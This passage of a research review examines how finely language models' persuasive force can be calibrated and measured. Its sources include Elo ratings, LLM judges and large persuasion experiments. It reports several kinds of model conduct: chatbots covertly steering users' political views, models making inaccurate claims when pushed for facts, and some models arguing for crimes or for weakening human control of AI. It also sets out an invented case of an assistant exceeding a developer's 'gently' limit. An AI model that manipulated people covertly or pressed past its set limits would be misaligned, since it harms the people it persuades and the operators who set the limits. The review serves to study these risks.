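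GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and picked the one with more of the quality being measured. The researchers measured conciseness by counting words instead. To save comparisons, they first rated a library of 300 texts thoroughly, then compared each new text with library texts that had similar ratings. In a simulation, this method needed as few as a third of the comparisons other methods needed.

The anger ratings look sensible, with "Let's work on this issue together" near 860 points, "I'm quite upset about this" near 1570, and "I won't tolerate this madness!" near 2130. The researchers also gave people pairs of texts with varying rating gaps and asked which was more intense. People's choices closely matched the percentages that the Elo formula predicts. GPT-3.5's choices matched them less closely.

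Zhou and colleagues then measured three things. Error is the distance between the average rating at each degree and its target, where the targets are evenly spaced between a minimum and a maximum that the researchers set beforehand:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}\left|r_c - r_c^*\right|, \qquad r_c^* = R_{\min} + \frac{c}{n-1}\left(R_{\max} - R_{\min}\right)$$

Here *c* is the degree requested, *n* the number of degrees, *r* the average rating delivered and *r\** the target. Spread is how much ratings vary between questions at the same degree. Relevance is the share of responses that GPT-4 Turbo judged to answer the question. For calibration, error measures spacing and range, and spread measures consistency.

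The researchers expected that models might interpret the same phrase differently, so they tried 20 phrases for each quality, from "serenely peaceful" to "utterly livid" for anger. Using a separate set of questions, they found the sequence of phrases that gave each model the best combined result. They then compared these tailored phrases with phrases chosen using the other models, and with one fixed set of adverbs for every quality, from "extremely not" through "a little bit" to "extremely". The table shows GPT-4's errors, apparently in steps of the ten-degree scale.

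| Quality | Phrases chosen for GPT-4 | Phrases chosen using other models | Fixed adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 |

Tailored phrases worked far better than fixed adverbs. Llama 2 70B also had larger errors with the fixed adverbs on all five qualities. The best phrase for producing formality at degree 3 was "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "neutral" for Llama 2 70B. A company that tunes its wording on one model therefore can't assume that the wording will work on another.

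GPT-4 had the smallest error of the six models on three of the five qualities. Larger models didn't always control the qualities better, though. The largest Llama 2 did worse than the smallest on anger, happiness and formality, and better on the other two.

Zhou and colleagues also edited the internal representations of the three smallest models, much like the activation steering described earlier. Prompting had the smaller error in 12 of 15 comparisons, averaging 1.22 against 1.59 for editing, but editing gave much more consistent lengths. Someone with only a chat window would therefore have lost little or nothing by relying on careful wording.

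Even GPT-4, whose averages were good, varied a lot from answer to answer, which matters to a user who writes only one letter. Its spread for anger was 1.03, about one full step. If the ratings follow a bell curve and neighbouring degrees are one step apart, then about a quarter of the time an answer written at degree 6 would be less angry than an answer to a different question written at degree 5.

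### Perfect order with poor spacing

An invented example puts a number on poor spacing. Suppose a model writes arguments at five levels of force, and their Elo ratings are 1000, 1010, 1020, 1030 and 1600. The order is perfect, so the rank correlation is 1. Even steps between the same end points would give different ratings:

| Level | Rating | Evenly spaced target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
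| 1 | 1010 | 1150 | 140 |
| 2 | 1020 | 1300 | 280 |
| 3 | 1030 | 1450 | 420 |
| 4 | 1600 | 1600 | 0 |

The errors total 840 points, an average of 168. A judge comparing levels 0 and 1 would pick the stronger text only 51% of the time, and it would take about 4,600 comparisons to distinguish that rate from a coin toss. For levels 3 and 4, the judge would pick the stronger text 96% of the time.

The choice of end points also matters. A second model might have ratings of 1000, 1025, 1050, 1075 and 1100. Its average error is zero against its own end points, although they are only 100 points apart. Its average error against a target range of 1000 to 1600 is 250, which is worse than the first model's. Taking the end points from a model's own output can therefore make a very narrow range look like excellent calibration, so Zhou and colleagues were sensible to fix the range in advance.

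### What a user means by "moderate"

Even spacing is a reasonable standard for a slider or a numbered scale, but it is harder to defend for words like "a little bit", "moderately" and "very", which aren't defined as equal steps apart.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, five of the ten fixed adverbs are negative (such as "extremely not angry" and "very not angry"), so "a little bit angry" is degree 5 and "moderately angry" is degree 7. If the scale runs from the calmest group of texts to the angriest, the target for "a little bit angry" is a text about as angry as "I'm quite upset about this", and the target for "moderately angry" is close to "I can't agree with this at all." Many people would expect something milder in both cases. A model that wrote something milder would be scored as making an error even though it had interpreted the words correctly.

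The fixed adverbs clearly failed to produce ten even steps, but that doesn't mean the models misunderstood them. The tailored phrases had an advantage because the researchers chose them partly for hitting evenly spaced targets.

A "moderate" argument could reasonably mean one halfway between the model's mildest and strongest arguments, one about as forceful as a typical newspaper editorial, or one just forceful enough that nobody would call it timid. The first meaning depends on the model, so a more powerful model's "moderate" argument would be more forceful for the same request. The second seems closer to how people use the word. Researchers could measure it by having readers label a large set of human-written arguments as mild, moderate or forceful, and using the typical rating of each group as the target for that label.

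A request such as "make it a bit stronger" needs another standard, that the reader should notice the change. If "notice" means that three out of four readers pick the new draft as the more forceful, the step must be at least 191 points. Five levels separated by steps of that size would span about 760 points. The steps don't have to be equal to meet this standard, but the first three in the invented example fall far short of the minimum.

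### Whether LLM judges see force as people do

All of this assumes that the judge rates force as a reader would. There is decent evidence of such agreement for emotion and style. Besides the human check by Zhou and colleagues, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people and found that automatic scores followed the human ones closely enough to replace them in later studies.

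There is much less direct evidence for persuasiveness. Labroo and colleagues showed three people GPT-4.1's rankings, one for each of six qualities, and asked whether they agreed. Agreement came to 14 points out of 18, with "somewhat agree" counting as half a point. Only three of the 18 responses concerned persuasiveness, and people who see a ranking before judging it may be inclined to accept it. The small scoring model that Pauli and colleagues trained is better evidence that software can track persuasive language, but it was trained on human comparisons, and a general-purpose model used as a judge may not apply the same standard.

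People do at least seem able to agree with one another about pressure. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, wrote short statements in which a user pushes a chatbot to change its answer. Each set varied a single clause. Four raters who didn't know the study's design rated how much pressure each statement put on the recipient. The averages include:

- "I disagree with that": 2.25
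- "That's wrong": 3.50
- "That's definitely wrong": 4.50
- "That answer is simply unacceptable": 6.00

The raters' agreement, an intraclass correlation, was 0.966, where 1 is perfect. That figure describes the reliability of the four raters' average. The standard conversion to a single rater is:

$$r_1 = \frac{r_4}{4 - 3r_4} = \frac{0.966}{4 - 3(0.966)} \approx 0.88$$

Agreement among the raters is still very good. People can also compare pressure across tactics, since the raters put "I work in this field" (4.00) between "That's wrong" and "That's definitely wrong". But these are one-line statements that the researchers wrote from a template to differ in strength. Agreement would probably be lower for 300-word arguments, which may open calmly and end urgently.

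The ratings also measure perceived pressure, not its effect. For GPT-6 Luna, one of the seven models Basta and colleagues tested, statements with higher ratings changed fewer answers.

### Length

A longer argument may seem more forceful just because it is longer. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and winning summaries were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losing ones. A 74% win rate corresponds to a gap of 182 Elo points. If judges of persuasion also preferred longer texts to this degree, a model could produce most of a noticeable step in persuasiveness just by writing more.

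Some of that preference may be deserved, because a longer summary can include more of the article. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the effect of length from that of content by testing judges on padded answers, where the extra words add nothing, and on truncated answers, which leave something out. A Llama judge favoured padding (a score of +0.44, where 0 is no preference), while Claude slightly disfavoured it (−0.12). Both usually rated truncated answers as worse. Researchers can therefore reduce length bias by choosing the judge carefully, but they should test it on padded arguments first.

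Matching the lengths also helps. When Zarei and colleagues held the summaries to 10% of the article's length, the longer one's win rate fell to 57%, or 49 points. Asking for the right length wasn't enough, since between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within a tenth of the target, depending on the model. The researchers had software count the words and return each draft with the size of the error until it met the target. Only four of 800 summaries still missed after 100 attempts.

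Fixing the length of an argument can weaken it, so it would be better to run the test both with and without a fixed length. If the levels differ greatly in persuasive force only when length is free, the model argues harder mainly by writing more.

### Separate scores for force and manipulation

People agree less when they have to name a tactic than when they rate pressure. The annotators in *ChatbotManip* agreed fairly well on whether a chatbot was manipulative but poorly on whether it had used guilt or gaslighting. Their agreement statistic isn't directly comparable with an intraclass correlation, but the difference is large. The study by Basta and colleagues shows the same pattern. Three coders agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had given in (a kappa of 0.907), but much less on whether its explanation gave the user's message any credit (0.472). Excluding answers from models that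 had misunderstood the question raised the second figure to 0.630.

Muir and colleagues found wide disagreement about persuasion techniques even when people had a description of each one. Participants rated each technique from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). Persistence averaged 4.17, but with a standard deviation of 1.97, so many people considered it ordinary persuasion and many others considered it close to coercion. Forcefulness averaged 6.44, nearly level with threats at 6.60. The instructions asked participants to imagine someone who wanted their money, free labour or help with a crime, which would make any forcefulness seem sinister. Even so, a single scale from persuasion to coercion clearly encourages people to treat force as a form of abuse.

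Annotators can agree closely. Two members of the same research team labelled real conversations using the seven broad strategies in their list, and their agreement was 0.97. They had helped develop the categories, so they knew exactly what each one meant. This suggests that clear definitions and practice matter more than any natural limit on what people can recognise.

A rubric can supply those definitions by describing what each score means. For persuasive text, it could have one score each for pressure, emotion and respect for the reader's choice, as in this invented example:

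| | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Doesn't ask the reader to agree or act | Recommends a view or an action | Demands agreement or immediate action |
| Emotion | Neutral wording | Some feeling, tied to relevant facts | Feeling dominates the text |
| Respect for choice | Misleads the reader or punishes refusal | Gives reasons the reader can check, but only for one side | Gives checkable reasons and acknowledges the other side |

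On this rubric, the forceful but honest car-ban text might score 3 for pressure, 3 for emotion and 2 for respect. The version with the false deadline might score 4, 1 and 0, and the calm lie about the shops 1, 0 and 0. The scores should stay separate, because a total would mostly measure how forceful the text is. If a researcher reversed the respect score and added up all three, the honest text would get 8 points for "manipulation intensity" and the calm lie only 5.

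Xu and colleagues found that when an LLM judge rates several criteria at once, the order of the criteria in the prompt changes the scores. Researchers can ask about each criterion separately or average the scores over different orders. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the score options, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit of averaging over ten, for the judges that improved.

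None of the studies described so far tested whether an LLM judge can separate force from manipulation in this way. The car-ban texts could be used for a simple test, because they include a mild honest argument, a mild lie, a forceful honest argument and a forceful argument with a false deadline. A good judge would give both honest texts low manipulation scores. If a judge scored the forceful honest text much higher than the mild one, it would be treating force as manipulation, and any study that used it would find that force and manipulation scores rise together.

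The judge would also need the facts. It can recognize from the text alone that "Write within the hour" is pressing, but it can't detect that the deadline is false unless someone tells it the council has set no date. The lie about the shops sounds as plausible as the truth, so a judge without the sales figures would probably accept it.

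## Whether more forceful text changes more minds

A strength setting could control how forceful a text sounds, which tactics it uses, and how far it changes people's minds. The tests described so far mostly measured tone and tactics. But campaigners who turn the setting up and companies that turn it down usually want to change how much the text persuades people, so it matters whether persuasion changes along with tone and tactics.

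People are poor judges of what changes their minds. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people changed their stance after 50% of a model's messages that used logical appeals, but rated only 34% of such messages as persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) therefore treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

### Asking for force and asking for facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared persuasive strategies on 76,977 UK adults. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

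Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was "Be as persuasive as you can". Six others specified an approach: facts and evidence, storytelling, the views of other people, the participant's moral values, the style of parliamentary debate, or "deep canvassing", which means drawing out someone's views before arguing. The eighth described all of these and let the model choose.

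The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.34 points, and the instruction to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.60, or 27% more. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.37 points, and the instructions to use moral values or deep canvassing did worse than the basic one.

"Be as persuasive as you can" already requests the highest degree of persuasion, but an instruction that named a method and no degree changed people's opinions more. The models could therefore be more persuasive than they were when told to be as persuasive as possible. The effect also differed between versions of the same model. Across the same mix of instructions, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.76 points, while one from August 2024 moved them by 8.62. A company could change how persuasive its product is just by updating the model.

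The researchers attribute the advantage of facts to the number of claims made. Instructions that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to change people's views more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, although its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

A later test suggests the 27% figure is less general than it seemed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared the request for information with a plain request to persuade in two experiments with 19,145 people, and found that the request for information had no overall advantage. For the second experiment, the table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people who took the model's side.

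| Model | Plain request to persuade | Request for information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their margins of error. The loss for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information request in the first experiment (12.7 points against 17.1). The best wording therefore depends on the model, and newer models may already use plenty of facts when simply asked to persuade.

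### What happens to accuracy

Asking for facts also made some models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims from their 2025 experiments and found that 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under the information instruction, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it persuaded people no more than it did with the ordinary information instruction. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims didn't predict more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. It seems more likely that models run short of accurate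 facts when they try to supply many.

Researchers therefore have to check accuracy separately from tone and manipulative cues. They also can't rely on the cues to predict a text's effect, because Akbulut and colleagues found that a higher cue rate didn't consistently bring more success.

### Expert persuaders and a slower model

If quantity matters this much, a model should be less persuasive when it has to write briefly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

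The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. The models, all instructed to provide information, still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also moved opinions 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the model, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the model would have written in their place. After coaching, they achieved their best result, moving opinions 9.7 points more than a control conversation did, but the model still led by 4.1 points.

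That lead disappeared when the researchers made the model write at a human pace and length. Its messages shrank from an average of 294 words to 55, and it took about 92 seconds to reply instead of less than one. The difference between this slower model and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The limits reduced the model's effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. At the earlier rate of 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims would have reduced the effect by 7.5 points, so the last claims in a long conversation probably add less than the first. People's ratings of the model fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, by about 11.8 points out of 100 each. Their ratings of how well it had understood them and how much they had enjoyed the conversation fell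 by little more than half as much.

This suggests that limiting length or information may restrain a model's effect more than softening its tone would. A model that politely gives 37 reasons could easily persuade people more than one that angrily gives three. However, the researchers imposed the word limit and the delay together, so either could explain some of the loss, and no group talked to an unhurried, wordy model with a milder tone. The restrained model was also still as persuasive as a coached champion, a level that would not be safe for every product.

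As with the summaries that Zarei and colleagues tested, asking for the right length wasn't enough. The researchers therefore reset the target every day to bring the overall average to the debaters' length:

$$\ell_t = \frac{E - p_t M_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here *E* is the desired average, *p* the share of the data already collected, *M* the average length so far, and *ℓ* the new target. If the desired average is 51 words and the first 40% of messages averaged 60, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. This corrects the average over many conversations, but any single message can still be too long.

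The effects also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A setting that controls the immediate effect could therefore have little bearing on what people believe months later.

### Confident wording

The evidence on persuasion conflicts most directly over certainty, one component of rhetorical intensity. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a persuader pushed them towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion. People chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a human.

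Claude used more maximizers, such as "completely" and "totally", which statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its lead. Boosters and hedges made no measurable difference. But using maximizers isn't enough to produce a lead, because DeepSeek V3 used them more often than Claude and had no reliable overall lead over the human persuaders. Claude's messages were also about five times as long as people's, so other features of its writing could have helped.

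In the comparison with expert persuaders, the models were more persuasive than the humans despite using fewer maximizers and boosters. They also used fewer hedges, and adjusting for all three kinds of word didn't reduce their lead. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Someone choosing between two quiz answers after a short chat has little to judge by except how sure the other party sounds, whereas a 14-minute conversation about policy allows time for evidence.

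Confident arguments may also become less persuasive with repetition. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first quiz question and shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently resisted one of these attempts, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

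In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, an LLM judge rated each conversation for ten strategies. Participants' attitudes changed less in conversations where the model challenged or rebutted them more, and in conversations with more hedging. They changed more in conversations with more calls to action. Rebuttal and pressure to act both make a text sound forceful, but they had opposite associations with attitude change. These are only correlations. A model has more to rebut when someone resists, and more reason to suggest signing a petition when someone already agrees.

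### Emotional and rational appeals

In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models for emotional or rational arguments on subjects such as the death penalty, and counted words associated with feeling and reasoning. The emotional arguments contained more emotional language, as expected, but also more words expressing certainty and more all-or-nothing language. Oddly, anger was more common in the rational arguments. Comparing "emotional" with "rational" prompts therefore isn't a clean test of emotion, because the arguments also differ in how certain and absolute their language is. The researchers didn't measure whether either kind of argument persuaded anyone.

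In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), models rewrote arguments using techniques such as imagery, storytelling and loaded words. Annotators rated 30 of the 32 sets of rewrites as more emotional than the originals on average, although individual annotators agreed only weakly with each other. The study also found that emotional framing made people worse at detecting fallacies. Such framing could therefore help fallacious arguments more than sound ones.

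The effect on decisions seems much weaker. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested eight versions of a charity chatbot, which varied in optimism, authority, and whether they reasoned emotionally or rationally. Which version people talked to had no significant effect on whether they decided to donate. People who felt more empathy, closeness and trust tended to donate more, but those feelings may not have caused the donations, since generous people may also warm more readily to a charity's chatbot. *Sensed but Not Told*, which reviews experiments of this kind, also reports that emotional language changed trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

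*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites earlier experiments in which emotionally framed political messages appeared to persuade less than logical ones.

### Changing an opinion and getting someone to act

The advantage of facts may also be limited to changing opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

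The researchers compared eight strategies, including emotional appeals, making a concrete plan to act, building up from small commitments, and giving information about the issue. Information was among the best strategies for changing opinions about the petition but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies worked best for getting signatures, at 23.7 points. Emotional appeals fell within this fairly narrow range, so there was no sign that emotion was either necessary or useless.

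Across the eight strategies, the effect on opinions was only weakly correlated with the effect on signing the petition (0.18). Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the correlation was also close to zero (0.05) across 15 conditions in the first experiment. Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't support the petition, and raised signing mainly among people who already supported it.

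In the car-ban illustration, facts about exhaust fumes might win over a sceptical driver, while "Write to your councillor" might get a sympathetic neighbour to do so. A single strength setting could raise one of these effects without the other. A limit on information could therefore be a poor safeguard for a shop or a charity, where the worry is usually about what people do with their money. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, a model that explained what donations achieve raised giving by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional fundraisers, even though their firm had years of experience with the same charity.

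### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot used by one of three groups quietly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

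The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the opinions had been votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

At first sight, this looks like a gentle approach failing and a forceful one succeeding. But the groups differed in much more than force:

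- 40% of the people assigned to covert argument never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.
- When the subject did come up, the chatbot spent a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.
- The covert chatbot slipped its argument into conversations about something else, while people in the open conversation gave the subject their full attention.
- The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas people may have seen the covert arguments days or weeks earlier.

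Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Adjusting for the people who never received a covert argument raised the estimate to 0.068. Among people with an opening for such an argument in the last 24 hours of the study, the adjusted estimate was 0.14, still much less than 0.36. The researchers warn against treating that comparison as causal.

In an earlier test on the same platform, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a similar instruction to favour it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, nearly five times the covert effect on basic income. The topics and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an understated instruction can work better when people are focused on discussing the subject.

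The open conversation also shows that obvious persuasion can succeed. Participants rated that conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher for "trying to persuade" than a neutral chat. The covert arguments raised that rating by only 0.13, yet people who received them were less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting a larger effect would have to raise political subjects more often or argue more forcefully, and that either would be easier to detect. They didn't test a more forceful covert version, so how much more persuasive it would be is unknown.

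### The same prediction at three strengths

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* comes closest to isolating the effect of persuasive intensity. Its 320 participants read descriptions of real people and predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a set amount. They also saw an AI prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation by GPT-4o. The prompts for these explanations differed only in their final instruction, and the explanations had similar average lengths.

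Compared with showing the prediction alone, only a neutral explanation produced a statistically reliable increase in how often people followed the AI. The persuasive explanation came close, and reliance declined again with the extreme one. The researchers had expected reliance to increase as the explanations became more persuasive. People also took much longer to decide after reading an extreme explanation, perhaps because they doubted it.

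None of the explanations changed how often participants were right. Participants who read explanations followed more of the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. About 31% of those who read neutral explanations did better than the AI, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive groups, but those differences could be due to chance.

Participants predicting a student's grade learned after every choice whether they had been right, so they could discover that a forceful explanation was wrong. Readers of a political argument rarely can, so the result may not apply to decisions about how to vote. The extreme texts also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the drop in reliance may reflect those tactics as much as the force itself. Even so, the AI gained most from the version written without any attempt to persuade. A calm text can be more persuasive than a heated one when it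 gives people reasons they find useful.

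## Whether an instruction can hold persuasion within a set limit

Suppose a charity that runs night shelters puts an assistant on its website, using a commercial model, with this instruction: "Answer questions about our work, and gently persuade visitors to give £10 a month." The case is invented, but the charity has done what many companies would do and put its whole limit into one adverb. The assistant could exceed that limit in at least four ways:

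- The model's floor is too high. If the mildest appeal it ever writes is "Without you, someone will sleep outside tonight", the word "gently" can't produce anything milder.
- The conversation drifts. A visitor says "not today", and the assistant gives another reason and asks again. Each message may be gentle, but five requests in a row are not.
- Another instruction conflicts with the limit. A few months later, the fundraising team adds "Maximise monthly sign-ups", and nobody removes or explains "gently".
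- The visitor asks for more. Someone types "I'm undecided, so really try to convince me", which is a reasonable thing to want and not what the charity asked for.

### What the published rules require

The conflicts between instructions are the easiest to settle in principle. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's (here, the charity's), then the user's, so a visitor can't lift the charity's limit. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a maths tutor to give only hints, a pupil tells it to ignore that and solve the problem, and the correct response is another hint. OpenAI also wants the model to mention such a conflict briefly, so the assistant could tell the undecided visitor that it would rather not press, and then offer facts about the shelters.

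Two instructions from the charity have the same rank. If they contradict each other and arrive in separate messages, the later one takes precedence, so a later "Maximise monthly sign-ups" could override an earlier "gently" without anyone intending it. The charity can prevent this by stating which takes priority, for example "Keep within these limits even if that means losing a sign-up."

OpenAI is permissive about persuasion itself, but a model must not steer people in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. Raising money is the charity's agenda, so it isn't clear that this rule restrains a fundraising assistant. The firmest rule is that no developer or user can authorise content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. This rule depends on the target and the tactic rather than on how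 forceful the content is, so it allows a persuasive speech for a candidate to a general audience, whether mild or fiery, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities.

OpenAI's rule against lying is a default that a developer can override only with an explicit instruction. Telling a model to argue "as strongly as possible" therefore doesn't permit a false deadline, because it doesn't explicitly ask for a lie. A charity that did ask for one would override this default, though it could still break OpenAI's separate usage policies. In a 2026 explanation of the document, OpenAI says it keeps relatively few rules that nobody can override, so that users and developers have more freedom.

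OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes on teenagers, false premises, and models' capabilities and limits, plus some small edits. None of the listed changes is about persuasion, so these rules probably still apply.

Other developers' rules have been less specific. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed several of them. An earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, since replaced, didn't mention persuasion directly, although it included instructions not to encourage illegal, violent or unethical behaviour. Google's guidelines for Gemini ruled out content that encourages dangerous activities or incites violence.

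According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when these practices cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish such outcomes from "process harm", the wrong done by undermining someone's reasoning, which occurs even if the attempt to manipulate them fails.

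A false deadline on the shelter's website would be a process harm to everyone who read it. But Article 5 of the AI Act would probably not cover it, since losing £10 is hardly significant harm. Talking a confused pensioner out of their savings might well count as significant harm. A lot of manipulation therefore falls outside the Act, though consumer and fundraising laws could be stricter. Akbulut and colleagues add that small harms to individuals can amount to a large one across a society, and that developers testing a model before release can observe its behaviour but not the eventual harm.

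These rules prohibit manipulation, harm, or persuasion aimed at certain targets, but none of them defines degrees of force, so the charity has to define "gently" for itself.

The developer also has to check that the model complies. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' own published rules and gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79%, with a lower score for avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 is now old, but OpenAI may not have tested its successors for manipulation either. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI decided to stop assessing the risk of persuasion or manipulation before releasing models, and to rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people use the models.

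### Limits that models set themselves

A model may also decline to persuade without any instruction from the charity. Kowal and colleagues measured this with 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless opinions through conspiracy theories to incitement to serious crimes. The model under test had to persuade a simulated user whose initial belief in the statement was at most 20 out of 100. One LLM judge decided whether each message attempted to persuade, and another identified refusals. The first judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of a sample that deliberately included hard cases.

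Every model tried to persuade on the harmless subjects every time. On the criminal ones, GPT-4o tried in 59 of 100 cases, although it refused all 100 when the user asked directly for help with the same acts. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30% of cases, while OpenAI's o3 refused in nearly all.

In their February 2026 update, Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the criminal subjects. The two models also refused 15–20% of the requests involving conspiracy theories or weakening human control of AI, which earlier versions had almost always accepted. Gemini 3 Pro was a step backwards because it would argue for almost anything, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had made attempts on only 35% of the criminal subjects. Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate was about 90% on a low reasoning setting and 25% on a high one, but the setting made no difference for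 the GPT and Claude models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but a company can still lose a limit that comes with a model when it upgrades the model or chooses a cheaper setting.

The 100% on harmless subjects is the most relevant result for the charity. A model's own limits determine which causes it will argue for, and it will always argue for a night shelter, but those limits don't control how hard it argues.

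Refusal would be a poor way to keep persuasion within a limit. A visitor who says "really try to convince me" should get neither a refusal nor the most forceful appeal the model can write. OpenAI gives an example of a response in between. A father who is leaning towards a candidate gives his age, family and interests, and asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to offer neutral information on his interests and general arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring the persuasion to him. It counts both a flat refusal and a direct attack on his candidate as violations. However, the recommended response removes the tailoring without reducing the force of the arguments.

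Kowal and colleagues also found that Qwen3 32B often kept talking about a criminal subject without refusing or arguing for it. Their main test can't measure how strongly a model argues, because a half-hearted argument and a passionate one both count as an attempt.

In a graded test, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were told to persuade at a randomly chosen intensity, and a judge rated the result on the same scale. With two levels, the rating matched the request 86% of the time for GPT-4o and 70% for Llama, compared with about 50% for guessing. With three levels, the figures were 58% and 44%, compared with about 33% for guessing. With 100 levels, they were 2% and 1%, compared with about 1% for guessing. On the 100-level scale, the judge often gave the same few ratings, such as 85.

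Three features of the test weaken this evidence that models can't follow fine gradations. A rating of 84 for a request of 85 counted as a miss, so the model could have kept the levels in nearly perfect order and still scored badly. The judge also rated how much of the message was persuasive rather than how forceful it was. The most serious problem is that the prompt defined 0 as making no effort at all but ended with an instruction to persuade "as if your life depends on it". At low levels, the model therefore had contradictory instructions, like the assistant told to be gentle and to maximise sign-ups. The low scores could come from the model, the judge or the contradiction.

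Milder wording does not always limit persuasion either. When the researchers removed that last sentence and the opening one, which described a research study, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade on 75% of the criminal topics.

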